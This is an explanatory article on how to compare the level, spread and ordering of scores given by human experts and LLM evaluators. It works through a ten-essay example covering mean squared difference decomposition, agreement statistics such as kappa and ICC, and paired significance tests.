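# Conservative and lenient scoring: comparing the level and spread of scores from human experts and AI evaluators

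## Experts and language models scoring the same work

A conservative scorer gives lower scores on average than another scorer gives the same work, and a lenient scorer gives higher ones. Researchers in educational measurement have studied strict and lenient human markers for about a century. The subject is current again because people now use large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to score essays, exam answers, research manuscripts and the output of other AI systems. When a model and a human expert score the same work, their scores can differ in average, in spread and in how they rank the pieces.

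### The set-up

The items are the pieces of work being scored, such as essays or summaries of news stories. Each item gets a number on a rating scale, and a rubric sets out how to choose that number. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance on measuring AI from a network of nine countries and the European Union, defines a rubric as a grading framework with a set of levels and explicit criteria that a response must meet to reach each one. The scorers are one or more human experts and an LLM evaluator, which is a language model instructed to score work, usually against a written rubric. Much of the literature calls it an "LLM-as-a-judge" or an "autograder".

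Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, studied 1,545 essays from a national trial exam in Estonia, 781 by ninth-graders and 764 by twelfth-graders. Two human assessors had scored every essay from 0 to 3 on each of nine criteria, including argumentation, vocabulary and punctuation, for a total of 0 to 27 points. The researchers then had several GPT and Gemini models score the essays one criterion at a time. The prompt (the written instruction a model receives) explained that the text was a ninth-grader's exam essay, repeated the assignment, described what earns 3, 2, 1 or 0 points on that criterion, and asked for the reasoning before the score. Some criteria are scored by counting mistakes, but others require judging whether a title is "captivating" or the vocabulary "rich and unique", and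 two careful people can easily score those differently.

Most prompts look broadly like the Estonian one. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, list the usual components: a role for the model, instructions, the criteria and their definitions, reference answers, the item itself and the output format. Some teams reuse the instructions written for human evaluators. Balasubramanian, O’Connor and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of DeepSeek AI and Human Reviewers in Structured Evaluation*, gave DeepSeek R1 the same instructions as their human reviewers, word for word. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, did much the same across 20 datasets wherever they had the original instructions, adding a line or two about the answer format. Giving humans and models the same text is fair in one sense, but Balasubramanian and colleagues concede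 that a model might do better with a more structured prompt.

The rubric and the scale both affect the scores that models give. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small, cheap models score answers the same as the most expensive models do when given the rubric, but that without it, scores rise and differ more between models. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), human and model scores agreed best on a scale of 0 to 5. A finding that a model is lenient therefore applies to the model together with its prompt, rubric and scale.

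People use LLM evaluators mostly for practical reasons. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, Williamson (2026) gives efficiency as the most common reason (less time, less money, fewer human experts), with more consistent marking as a further hope. Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the whole ninth-grade set, nine passes per essay, for around $20. AI research can involve even larger volumes, which would be hard for a human panel to score. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) took 1,600 machine-written news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and had 17 models rate them again, producing almost 109,000 new ratings.

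Ofqual's rules do not allow an AI system alone to determine a student's mark, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. This check produces two sets of scores for the same work.

### Ten essays, two scorers

Take a made-up case. An expert and an LLM evaluator each score the same ten essays on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Essay | Expert | Model | Signed difference (model minus expert) |
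|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| **Mean** | **5.4** | **6.4** | **+1.0** |
| **Standard deviation** | **2.22** | **1.17** | |

The signed difference is the model's score minus the expert's on one item, so it is positive when the model scored the essay higher. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), a study of models that assess how risky a merchant is, uses the same calculation but subtracts the average score of 26 payment-industry experts. In the made-up data, the model scores the weakest essay three points higher than the expert does, matches the expert on essays 8 and 9, and scores the best essay one point lower.

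The mean measures score level. It is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores, which is 54/10 = 5.4 for the expert and 64/10 = 6.4 for the model.

The standard deviation measures the spread of scores, and is roughly how far a typical score lies from its own column's mean. It is the square root of the variance, which is the sum of the squared distances from the mean divided by one less than the number of scores. The expert's squared distances add up to 44.4, and dividing by 9 gives a variance of 4.93 and a standard deviation of 2.22. The model's add up to 12.4, which gives a standard deviation of 1.17.

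The correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to +1, how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Here it is 0.95, which is very high. But correlation does not measure the level of the scores, and adding two points to every model score would leave it at 0.95. For this reason, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) warn in *Judge's Verdict* that a model could correlate perfectly with human scorers while being consistently too harsh or too lenient.

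All these figures come from ten essays, and another ten would give somewhat different ones. Two further terms deal with that uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, worked out by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one in the sample if there were really no difference at all. (It is not the probability that there is no difference, though people often read it that way.)

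### Why the two scores of an essay form a pair

Both scorers scored every essay (a crossed design), so differences between the essays don't affect the comparison of their averages. If the expert had scored only essays 1 to 5 and the model only essays 6 to 10, the expert's mean would be 3.6 and the model's 7.4. The model would look 3.8 points more lenient, nearly four times the real difference. If the halves were swapped, the same individual scores would give the expert a mean of 7.2 and the model 5.4, and the model would look stricter than the expert.

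This cannot happen with a crossed design, because a weak essay is weak for both scorers. Subtracting one score from the other within each pair removes whatever the essay contributes equally to both. The ten remaining differences, rather than the twenty separate scores, are the data for any question about who scores higher.

Models make large crossed designs, in which every rater scores every essay, practical. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese-language essays three times each, then moved on to 1,400 English ones. Human experts are harder to recruit, so it is sensible to divide the essays among them, but this makes disagreement with a model harder to interpret. In *iRULER* (2026), a study of AI feedback on writing, two English tutors checked a model's scores on 96 essays. Both tutors read 24 of the essays, and each read half of the other 72. On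 those 72, the model can be compared with only one tutor, so if one tutor is stricter, part of the apparent disagreement with the model is really disagreement between the tutors.

### Conservative compared with whom?

In the ten-essay example, the model is lenient relative to the expert, or equivalently, the expert is conservative relative to the model. Both terms require a stated reference scorer. So does severity, which measures how much lower a scorer tends to score than the reference. The model's severity relative to the expert is −1.0, where the negative sign indicates leniency.

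Whether a model looks conservative can depend on whose scores it is compared with. In *PsychAgent* (2026), a study of AI counsellors, one model's ratings of the counselling sessions were almost level with one human rater's (an average difference of −0.022), but the same ratings were "more consistently conservative" than another's (−0.043). Both gaps are too small to support much of a conclusion. The effect is more striking in the merchant-risk study, where the models that looked self-critical next to the other models' consensus were the closest to the human experts.

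Sunkavalli tested how much severity results depend on the choice of zero point. The human scores for the Portuguese essays were a doubtful reference because they came from public essay-correction websites, with no record of who had given them. Measuring every model against the average of all the models moved the zero point but did not change the models' order from strictest to most lenient or the distance between the two extremes. Doubts about the human scores therefore undermine the claim that a model is stricter than people, but not comparisons among models.

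Some researchers also use "conservative" for a scorer who stays near the middle of the scale, which causes confusion. Balasubramanian and colleagues write of the "conservatism" of first-year medical students who reviewed neurosurgery manuscripts and mostly gave the middle score of 2 out of 3. Yet the students' totals averaged 11.2 out of 15, against 10.8 for the journal's editor, so they were slightly lenient relative to the editor in average level. *Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (2024) similarly calls GPT-4 "risk averse" for avoiding both low and high grades. This habit is usually called central tendency, the term used in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026). It is safer to use that term and keep "conservative" for low averages.

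### One expert, a panel or a settled score

"The expert's score" can mean at least three things, and each makes a different reference.

The simplest benchmark is one expert's score. It is cheap and often realistic, since a single examiner or editor decides many cases alone, but it reflects that person's own severity. Balasubramanian and colleagues, whose only expert was the journal's editor-in-chief, say their results show agreement with one editorial viewpoint rather than with expert opinion in general. Exam boards sometimes treat one senior examiner's mark as the "definitive mark". Williamson points out that a range of marks may be legitimate when marking involves judgement, and that it is then better to speak of *agreement* with the senior examiner than of accuracy.

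Karjus and colleagues used the mean of two assessors' scores as their reference, and Han and colleagues used the mean of three. Averaging reduces the effect of any one assessor's severity, but a strict panel still has a strict average. An average of two whole-number scores often ends in a half, which a model that gives only whole numbers can't match exactly, as Karjus and colleagues note. Averages also tend to range less widely than the individual scores behind them, because one expert's high mark and another's low one partly cancel. A model's scores could therefore look too narrowly spread compared with a single expert's scores but normal compared with a panel's averages.

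An adjudicated score is one set by resolving a disagreement between scorers. In Estonia's real twelfth-grade exam, the grade is the mean of two experts' scores, but if those differ by more than 30%, the essay gets a third review, as 8.5% of 7,672 essays did in 2024. Adjudication and averaging can produce quite different scores. If two experts give an essay 3 and 7, the average is 5, which neither chose, while an adjudicator may well decide that the 7 was right.

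Researchers with many raters can estimate the score a rater of average severity would have given, called a "fair average". *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) uses this as its standard for judging both single raters and plain averages.

The choice of experts to compare a model with matters more when the experts disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded answers to the Thai bar exam. On the disputed answers, one examiner marked low and the other two marked higher, and 22 of the 26 models aligned with the higher marks. Those models are lenient on these answers compared with the lone examiner, but not necessarily compared with the majority. Agreement between models and humans also varies with the human raters' expertise. When Cong and colleagues compared their larger models with all eight human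 raters, the correlation between the two groups' estimates of summary quality was 0.41; with only the three experts, it rose to 0.69. Bavaresco and colleagues found the opposite in their datasets, where every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts.

Suppose a single experienced examiner scored the ten essays. The model is more lenient than the examiner, scoring the essays a point higher on average, and its scores are about half as spread out. It gives the same score to some essays that the examiner scores differently, but it never ranks two essays in the opposite order. Is the model a worse judge than the examiner?

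## Level, spread and order as separate kinds of disagreement

A common summary of the disagreement between the model and the examiner is the mean squared difference, which is the average of the squared differences between their scores. For the ten essays, the squared differences add up to 22, so the mean squared difference is 2.20. This figure is exactly the sum of three parts, which come from differences in level, differences in spread and imperfect correlation. The correlation part roughly, but not exactly, reflects differences in how the two order the essays.

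### Splitting the mean squared difference

D is the mean signed difference (+1.0), sₘ and sₑ are the standard deviations of the model's and the expert's scores, and r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The variances here use a divisor of 10, the number of essays, instead of 9, so the standard deviations are slightly smaller than in the earlier table. They are 1.114 for the model and 2.107 for the expert.

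The variance of any set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Applied to the ten signed differences, and rearranged, this gives:

mean squared difference = D² + variance of the differences

In numbers, 2.20 = 1.00 + 1.20. The variance of the differences depends in turn on how much each scorer's scores vary and how closely the two sets move together:

variance of the differences = sₘ² + sₑ² − 2r sₘsₑ

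If r were exactly 1, the right-hand side would be a perfect square, (sₘ − sₑ)². For any lower r it is larger than that by 2sₘsₑ(1 − r). Putting the steps together:

mean squared difference = D² + (sₘ − sₑ)² + 2sₘsₑ(1 − r)

2.20 = 1.00 + 0.99 + 0.21

Level and spread each account for about 45% of the disagreement between the examiner and the model, so the correlation of 0.95 reflects only the remaining 10%.

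Researchers who compare computer simulations with measurements have used this identity for years. Kobayashi and Salam (2000), in *Comparing Simulated and Measured Values Using Mean Squared Deviation and its Components*, applied it to comparisons that others had published. The usual correlation and regression analysis tended to identify the cases with low correlations, while the mean squared difference identified those where the simulation was furthest from the measurements. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, use the same identity to explain why an AI model's error can keep falling during training after the correlation has stopped improving. The model is still correcting the mean and spread of its predictions.

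You can't identify the kind of disagreement from the total alone, because many different mixtures of the three parts add up to the same figure, as Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009) point out in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, a study of river-flow models. For example, a second model with exactly the examiner's mean and spread but a correlation of 0.75 would also have a mean squared difference of 2.20. Yet it would disagree with the examiner about which essays are better, which the first model hardly does.

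The correlation part measures how far the paired scores fall from a straight line, and they can do so even if the two scorers never rank a pair of essays in opposite orders. The model never reverses the examiner's order, so its 0.21 comes from ties and uneven steps. For example, the examiner gives essays 3 and 4 the same score and the model doesn't. The size of this part also depends on the two standard deviations. A model that gave every essay a 6 would have a standard deviation of zero, and so a correlation part of zero, even though it couldn't tell the essays apart. A small correlation part is therefore reassuring only if the correlation is also high.

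### The older names for rating errors

Most of the terms that educational measurement uses for human markers' errors fit this scheme. Leniency and severity are differences in level, distinguished by the sign of D, which squaring removes.

Central tendency and restriction of range both concern spread. Restriction of range means that the scores bunch within a narrow band anywhere on the scale, and central tendency is the narrower case in which they stay near the middle. Someone who gives every essay an 8 or a 9 is restricting the range but not showing central tendency. The model in the example uses only the scores from 5 to 8, so its range is also restricted, slightly above the middle of the scale. A narrow spread is an error only if the essays differ more than the scores suggest. If ten essays are nearly equal in quality, ten similar scores are correct.

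Halo is a different matter. It arises when a scorer gives several sub-scores and a general impression of the work colours all of them, so that an essay with a sophisticated argument also gets high marks for punctuation it didn't earn. The decomposition above compares two scorers' totals, whereas halo is a pattern among one scorer's sub-scores. Two markers could agree on every total and still differ a great deal in halo. (It can affect the spread of totals indirectly, because sub-scores that rise and fall together add up to more extreme totals.)

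Halo is also hard to measure because good writers tend to be good at most things, so their sub-scores should correlate even without it. Sunkavalli estimated it from the correlations that remained among sub-scores after a statistical model had accounted for each essay's overall quality. A first comparison suggested that language models had more halo than trained human markers, but it used different essays and rubrics for the two groups. When models and humans scored the same essays on the same traits, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human markers, and Sunkavalli leaves open whether models have more halo than humans. Asking for each sub-score in a separate request roughly halved the median remaining correlation across six cheap models, from 0.31 to 0.16.

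### Cronbach's components of accuracy

The psychologist Lee Cronbach made a similar split in the 1950s, when psychologists were testing how well people understand each other. They had a judge predict how other people would fill in a questionnaire, and took the gap between predictions and answers as a measure of empathy or insight. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that preceded a better-known 1955 article, showed that this gap mixes four components. The scheme also applies to essay scoring if essays replace the people and rubric criteria replace the questions.

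| Component | Cronbach's judges | Scorers of essays |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | Error in the average of all predictions | Scoring too high or too low overall |
| Differential elevation | Error in predicting whose answers run high or low | Error about which essays are better overall |
| Stereotype accuracy | Error in predicting the average answer to each question | Error about which criteria attract high scores |
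| Differential accuracy | Error in predicting one person's particular answers, after allowing for the rest | Error about one essay's particular strengths and weaknesses |

Elevation is another name for the level difference. Each of the other three components splits into two spreads and a correlation, as the variance of the differences did above.

On elevation, Cronbach wrote that a judge who uses the same region of the scale as everyone else "need not have superior insight". One study had found that group leaders were better than other members at predicting what percentage of the group would agree with various statements. But its accuracy score combined elevation with stereotype accuracy, so the leaders may have used the right part of the percentage scale more often without knowing any more about their group.

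The components are mathematically separate but may not be independent in practice. Cronbach cites an experiment by Lorge and Diamond in which judges estimated what share of people would pass each question in an ability test. After the judges learned the true difficulty of a few questions, the average correlation between their estimates and the right answers rose from 0.56 to 0.73 for the poorest judges and from 0.73 to 0.77 for the best. A shift in level alone would not change a correlation, so either the hints also improved how the judges ordered the questions, or part of the gain was regression to the mean among judges picked for having done badly.

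Cronbach also showed, counterintuitively, that someone who can't judge perfectly should not try to match the true spread. A teacher who knows that pupils' IQs have a standard deviation of 16 will still make smaller squared errors by guessing within a narrower range. The best spread is the true one multiplied by the correlation between the guesses and the true values. Suppose a model's scores have the same mean as an expert's and correlate 0.5 with them. If they are spread as widely as the expert's, their mean squared difference from the expert's scores is no better than if every essay were given the expert's average score. Halving the spread reduces that difference by a quarter. Gupta and colleagues found the same effect in river-flow models, where tuning for the smallest squared error favours simulations that vary too little.

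Compressed scores can therefore be a sensible response to uncertainty, but uncertainty doesn't justify the amount of compression in the ten-essay example. With a correlation of 0.95, the model's best standard deviation would be about 2.0, but its actual standard deviation was 1.1.

### What each agreement statistic measures

Studies that compare models with experts rarely report level, spread and order separately. They usually give one or more agreement statistics, each of which depends on a different combination of the three. Shifting all the model's scores by the same amount and recalculating the statistics shows how they differ. The table gives the results for the ten essays. Subtracting two points from every model score puts the model one point below the examiner on average, and adding two puts it three points above.

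| Statistic | As scored (1 point above) | Lowered (1 point below) | Raised (3 points above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed difference | +1.0 | −1.0 | +3.0 |
| Mean squared difference | 2.20 | 2.20 | 10.20 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
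| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Lin's concordance coefficient | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

The correlation used so far is Pearson's. Adding a constant to one scorer's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change it. Spearman's correlation uses ranks instead of scores, so it stays the same under any change that preserves the order, even one that stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Neither measures differences in level or spread. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, models with almost the same correlation with the human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 in average severity. Because correlation misses such differences, *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, adds the average absolute difference. It also checks agreement on pass or fail, since a high correlation doesn't guarantee agreement at the pass mark.

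**The intraclass correlation.** This statistic is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between essays, and it has two forms. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* uses the absolute-agreement form. For n essays and k scorers the formula is:

(MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (k − 1)MSE + (k/n)(MSR − MSE))

Here MSI measures variation between essays (5.64 in the example), MSR measures variation between scorers (5.00) and MSE measures the remaining variation (0.67). The result is 0.69. The consistency form omits the last term of the denominator, which contains MSR, and gives 0.79. If a paper reports "the ICC" without saying which form it used, readers can't tell whether differences in severity affect the result. The name "consistency" can also mislead, because this form ignores differences in level but still falls when scorers differ in spread. That is why it is 0.79 here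 when the correlation is 0.95.

**Quadratically weighted kappa** compares the disagreement between two scorers with the disagreement expected by chance. It equals 1 minus the mean squared difference between their scores divided by the mean squared difference expected after shuffling one scorer's scores among the essays. That expected difference is the sum of the two variances and D², or 4.44 + 1.24 + 1.00 = 6.68, so kappa is 1 − 2.20/6.68 = 0.67.

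An offset lowers kappa, as the last column of the table shows. But you can't tell from a kappa of 0.67 that there is an offset or how large the disagreement is in points, and kappa is the same whether the model is a point too lenient or a point too strict. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, which deals with medical rating scales, therefore recommends reporting at least one measure that isn't corrected for chance alongside one that is.

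**Lin's concordance coefficient.** If two scorers agree perfectly, their paired scores lie on a 45-degree line through the origin. *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989) introduced a measure of how close the scores come to that line. VSNi, which makes the statistics program Genstat, writes it as Pearson's correlation multiplied by a correction factor for differences in level and spread. For the ten essays, the correlation is 0.95 and the factor is 0.70, so the coefficient is 0.67. The coefficient equals quadratically weighted kappa when scores are whole numbers and variances are divided by n, so reporting both repeats the same result. The factored version is more useful because it shows how much of the shortfall comes from something other than correlation. The R function described in R Documentation's *epi.ccc* also returns the shifts in level and spread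 as separate numbers.

Comparing two statistics can help show how scorers disagree, even when neither statistic is enough alone. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three models judge the same 200 outputs on each of several measures. On one measure, their agreement was only 0.42 by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, falls when scorers differ in level. Spearman's correlation would have been much higher than alpha if the models had ranked the outputs alike and only used different parts of the scale. The two statistics were nearly identical across the measures, so calibration alone doesn't explain the low agreement.

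Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, reviewed 24 papers and found that the papers rarely explained choices such as how to treat ties or missing verdicts. Their mathematical results concern yes-or-no verdicts, for which Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation and three other popular coefficients are all equal. Plain kappa adds information because it falls below that shared value whenever the model and the human give yes verdicts at different rates.

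If a score of 6 or more counts as a pass, the examiner passes five of the ten essays and the model passes those five and two more. The correlation between their verdicts is 0.65 and kappa is 0.60, and the two figures differ because the pass rates differ. Both figures would be the same if the examiner had passed the seven and the model only the five, so neither shows which of them is more lenient. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore ask researchers to publish the full two-by-two table of verdicts, because strictness or leniency is "often the most actionable diagnosis". For scores on a scale such as 1 to 5, they recommend weighted kappa or a similar measure. That measure alone also wouldn't show which scorer gives higher scores on average, so the two means should be reported with it.

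### Offsets that change along the scale or between criteria

The model is one point more lenient than the examiner only on average. A straight line fitted to the scores predicts that the model will give about 3.7 points plus half the examiner's score. By that line, the model is lenient on essays the examiner scores below about 7.4 and strict on those above.

If the model had scored every essay one point higher, all of the disagreement would have been in the level part. An offset that changes steadily along the scale, as this one does, also produces a spread part. An offset that depends on something unrelated to quality, such as the essay's topic, adds mainly to the correlation part. Subtracting one point from all the model's scores would remove the 1.00 due to level and leave the other 1.20 unchanged.

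Regression to the mean can make a second scorer look compressed when there is nothing wrong with their scores. An essay that got a very low score from one marker probably got it partly through bad luck, so almost any second marker will score it higher, and the reverse holds at the top. On a 1,000-point scale, Sunkavalli's models averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays and 216 below it on the strongest fifth. To see how much of this was real, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays that two trained people had each marked, sorted the essays by one person's scores and compared the models' scores with the other person's. The pattern held in two sets, disappeared in a third and reversed in the fourth.

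The same caution applies to *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026). A human annotator gave higher scores than the model judge across 180 outputs, and the gap was largest for the outputs the judge had rated lowest. Sorting the outputs by the judge's ratings would by itself produce some of that extra gap.

Offsets can also differ between the criteria of a rubric. Suppose a model scores vocabulary a point higher than the examiner does and argumentation a point lower. The totals match, so statistics calculated on them will miss the problem, but a student who relies on the sub-scores will work on the wrong skill. In Cronbach's terms, the model has the right elevation but poor stereotype accuracy. Using separate criteria can itself change how strict a model is. When Sunkavalli asked 11 models for one overall score instead of five sub-scores on the same essays, the change in severity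 ranged across models from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. An offset measured with one rubric may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model and essays.

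## How to test for a difference in score level

On average, the model scored the ten essays one point higher than the examiner did. With so few essays, the gap could be due to chance, and several tests can check this.

### The paired t-test

The calculation starts from the ten signed differences: 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and −1. Their mean is 1.0 and their standard deviation is 1.15. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 10 gives the standard error, 0.365, which is roughly how far the mean difference would move from one batch of ten essays to the next. The test statistic, t, is the mean divided by its standard error:

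t = 1.0 / 0.365 = 2.74

If there were no true difference, t would follow the t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom (one less than the number of differences). A value at least this far from zero, in either direction, would come up about 2% of the time, so p is about .02. The 95% confidence interval is 1.0 ± 2.26 × 0.365, or 0.17 to 1.83, where 2.26 is the multiplier for 9 degrees of freedom. So the model is probably more lenient than the examiner, plausibly by anything from a fifth of a point to nearly two points.

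Running an unpaired t-test here is an easy mistake. It treats the 20 scores as two unrelated groups, even though both scorers read the same essays, so it counts the difference between weak and strong essays as noise. The gap is still one point, but the standard error is √(4.93/10 + 1.38/10) = 0.79, which gives t = 1.26, a p-value of about .22, and an interval from −0.67 to 2.67.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which applies standard statistics to tests of language models, Miller (2024) calls pairing a "free" gain in precision. The gain is large here because the two sets of scores are highly correlated. Pairing reduces the variance of the mean difference from 0.63 to 0.13. Miller also asks researchers to publish the correlation with the two standard errors, so that readers can calculate the paired standard error without the raw scores. The formula is the earlier one for the variance of the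 differences, with standard errors in place of standard deviations.

### Ranks and sign flips

The t-test assumes that the differences are independent and that their mean roughly follows a bell curve. The second assumption is rarely a problem with hundreds of essays, but it is hard to check with only ten whole-number differences. Two other tests don't require the second assumption.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test drops the two zero differences and ranks the other eight by size, ignoring their signs. The five differences of size 1 share rank 3, the two of size 2 share rank 6.5, and the one of size 3 has rank 8. Only essay 10 has a negative difference, so the negative ranks add up to 3 out of a total of 36. If plus and minus were equally likely for each of these eight essays, all 256 patterns of signs would be equally likely. In six of them the negative ranks add up to 3 or less, and in another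 six the positive ranks do, so p = 12/256, or .047.

A sign-flip permutation test uses the same 256 patterns but with the actual differences instead of their ranks. It counts the patterns whose mean is at least 1.0 away from zero. There are again 12, so p is 12/256, or .047. The two tests can give different p-values, and they match here largely because so many of the differences are tied.

The original Wilcoxon test was designed for measurements fine enough that ties are rare, but essay scores often tie. When there are ties, some programs switch to an approximation, which gives a p-value of .037 for these data, so it helps if a paper names the version it used.

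Wilcoxon's test assumes that the differences scatter symmetrically around their centre. The sign-flip test assumes that, without a real difference, each essay's two scores could just as easily have been swapped. A model that compresses the scale can break both assumptions. If such a model scores a batch with many middling essays and a few terrible ones, the differences will be lopsided even when their average is zero, which may partly explain a small p-value.

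Researchers use Wilcoxon's test both as a backup and as the main test. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) used it to check their planned comparisons between prompts. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) relied on it to test whether five models' average offsets from human scores differed from zero. For the ten essays, the choice between .02 and .047 matters little.

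### What counts as one observation

All of these tests treat the ten differences as independent. Suppose the model had scored every essay three times and given each essay the same score each time. Entering all 30 differences would raise t to 4.92 and push the p-value below .0001 without adding any information about the model's leniency. The remedy is to average the runs for each essay first and then test the ten averages.

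In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had 15 counselling experts and four AI systems rate 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. Each system rated every session three times. For each session, the researchers compared the average of a system's three runs with the experts' average. They describe the repeated runs as "not independent human-like raters".

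Repeated runs help a little because they average out a model's random variation between runs, but they can't make up for having few essays. In Sunkavalli's Portuguese data, the run-to-run variance was 1,877, while the variance from the models' stable disagreements about particular essays was 3,471. By those figures, scoring each essay three times instead of once would shrink the standard error of the difference between two models by about an eighth, whereas tripling the number of essays would shrink it by about two fifths.

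Some researchers remove run-to-run variation by setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. Miller advises against this because it can also change the average score. In Sunkavalli's audit the effect was small. For all 11 models tested, severity at temperatures 0 and 0.7 differed by no more than 9 points out of 1,000.

Essays can also come in clusters. Suppose five students wrote the ten essays, two each, in the order of the table. The model's leniency may depend on a student's style, in which case a second essay by the same student adds less information than an essay by a different student would. Averaging each student's two differences leaves five values: 2.5, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. Their mean is still 1.0, but t is now 2.0 on 4 degrees of freedom and p is about .12. The same problem arises when the same AI system wrote many of the summaries being scored.

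The effect of clustering varies a lot between tests. Miller recalculated the standard errors of language models' scores on reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H.

The cluster bootstrap deals with this by drawing five students at random from the five, with repeats allowed, keeping both essays of each student drawn, and calculating the mean difference. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of those means gives the confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, also treats repeated runs of the same question this way.

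Five clusters are too few for the method to be reliable. Even the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples single essays, gives intervals that are slightly too narrow in small samples. For the ten essays it gives 0.3 to 1.7, which is somewhat narrower than the t interval. Corsi and colleagues resampled individual pieces of coursework, but their 761 pieces came from only 87 assignments. If a model's errors are similar within an assignment, the intervals they report are too narrow.

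### From one examiner to examiners in general

So far we have considered only uncertainty about the essays. A claim that the model is more lenient than experts in general also depends on which experts took part.

Suppose two colleagues of the examiner score the same ten essays, and their averages are 6.0 and 6.6, compared with the examiner's 5.4. The three averages have a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. If we treat the three as a sample of all such experts, the 95% interval for the average expert is about 4.5 to 7.5, and the model's 6.4 is well inside it. The model may well be more lenient than the first examiner, but three experts are too few to tell whether it is more lenient than experts in general. Having the same three score a thousand essays wouldn't help much, because most of the uncertainty would come from having only three experts.

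A mixed model handles both kinds of uncertainty at once. For essay i and scorer j:

scoreᵢⱼ = μ + βxⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the experts' average, and xⱼ is 1 for the language model and 0 for an expert, so β is the difference in level. The term uᵢ is how much better or worse essay i is than the average essay, vⱼ is how lenient scorer j is compared with others of the same kind, and eᵢⱼ is the remainder. The essay and scorer terms are "random effects", which means the analysis treats them as draws from wider populations and estimates how much each population varies, rather than estimating a fixed value for each essay and scorer. The standard error of β therefore reflects the number of experts as well as the number of essays.

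With one examiner and one model, β and v cannot be estimated separately because each group has only one member. Leaving out v reduces the analysis to the paired t-test, with t = 2.74, and the conclusion applies only to that examiner.

Mixed models can also handle missing ratings. In Kiuchi and colleagues' study, only 8 to 10 of the 15 experts rated any one session, and the main analysis included random effects for both sessions and evaluators. It also tested whether the offset depended on which of three AI counsellors had run the session. It did for four of the five qualities rated, so a single average offset would have hidden these differences. However, the study's bootstrap intervals came from resampling sessions but not experts, so they describe only this particular panel.

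The number of experts matters more when experts disagree. The two trained markers in each of Sunkavalli's English essay sets differed in average score by only about 1% of the scale, so a third marker with the same training would probably have changed little. The counselling experts had no joint training for the task, and the reliability of a single expert's rating ranged from 0.03 to 0.26, where 1 is perfect.

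### When the numbers are only an order

Comparing means assumes that the step from 4 to 5 is equal to the step from 8 to 9, but scorers may not see them as equal. For example, suppose one scorer rates two essays fair and fair, and another rates them weak and excellent, on a scale of poor, weak, fair, good and excellent numbered 1 to 5. The second scorer's mean is higher, 3.5 against 3.0. But if good and excellent are only slightly better than fair, so that the five labels are worth 1, 2, 3, 3.3 and 3.6, the second scorer's mean drops to 2.8 and that scorer looks stricter.

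This problem is unlikely to change the result for the ten essays. When each set of scores is sorted from lowest to highest, the model's score is at least as high as the examiner's at every position except the top, where the examiner gave a 9 and the model an 8. If only that 9 were revalued, it would have to be worth more than 19 on the present scale for the examiner's average to exceed the model's.

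The ends of the scale cause a different distortion. In Kiuchi and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave every session with one of the AI counsellors 5 out of 5 for overall quality in all three runs. A difference in means can't show how much higher Gemini's scores would have been if the scale had gone above 5.

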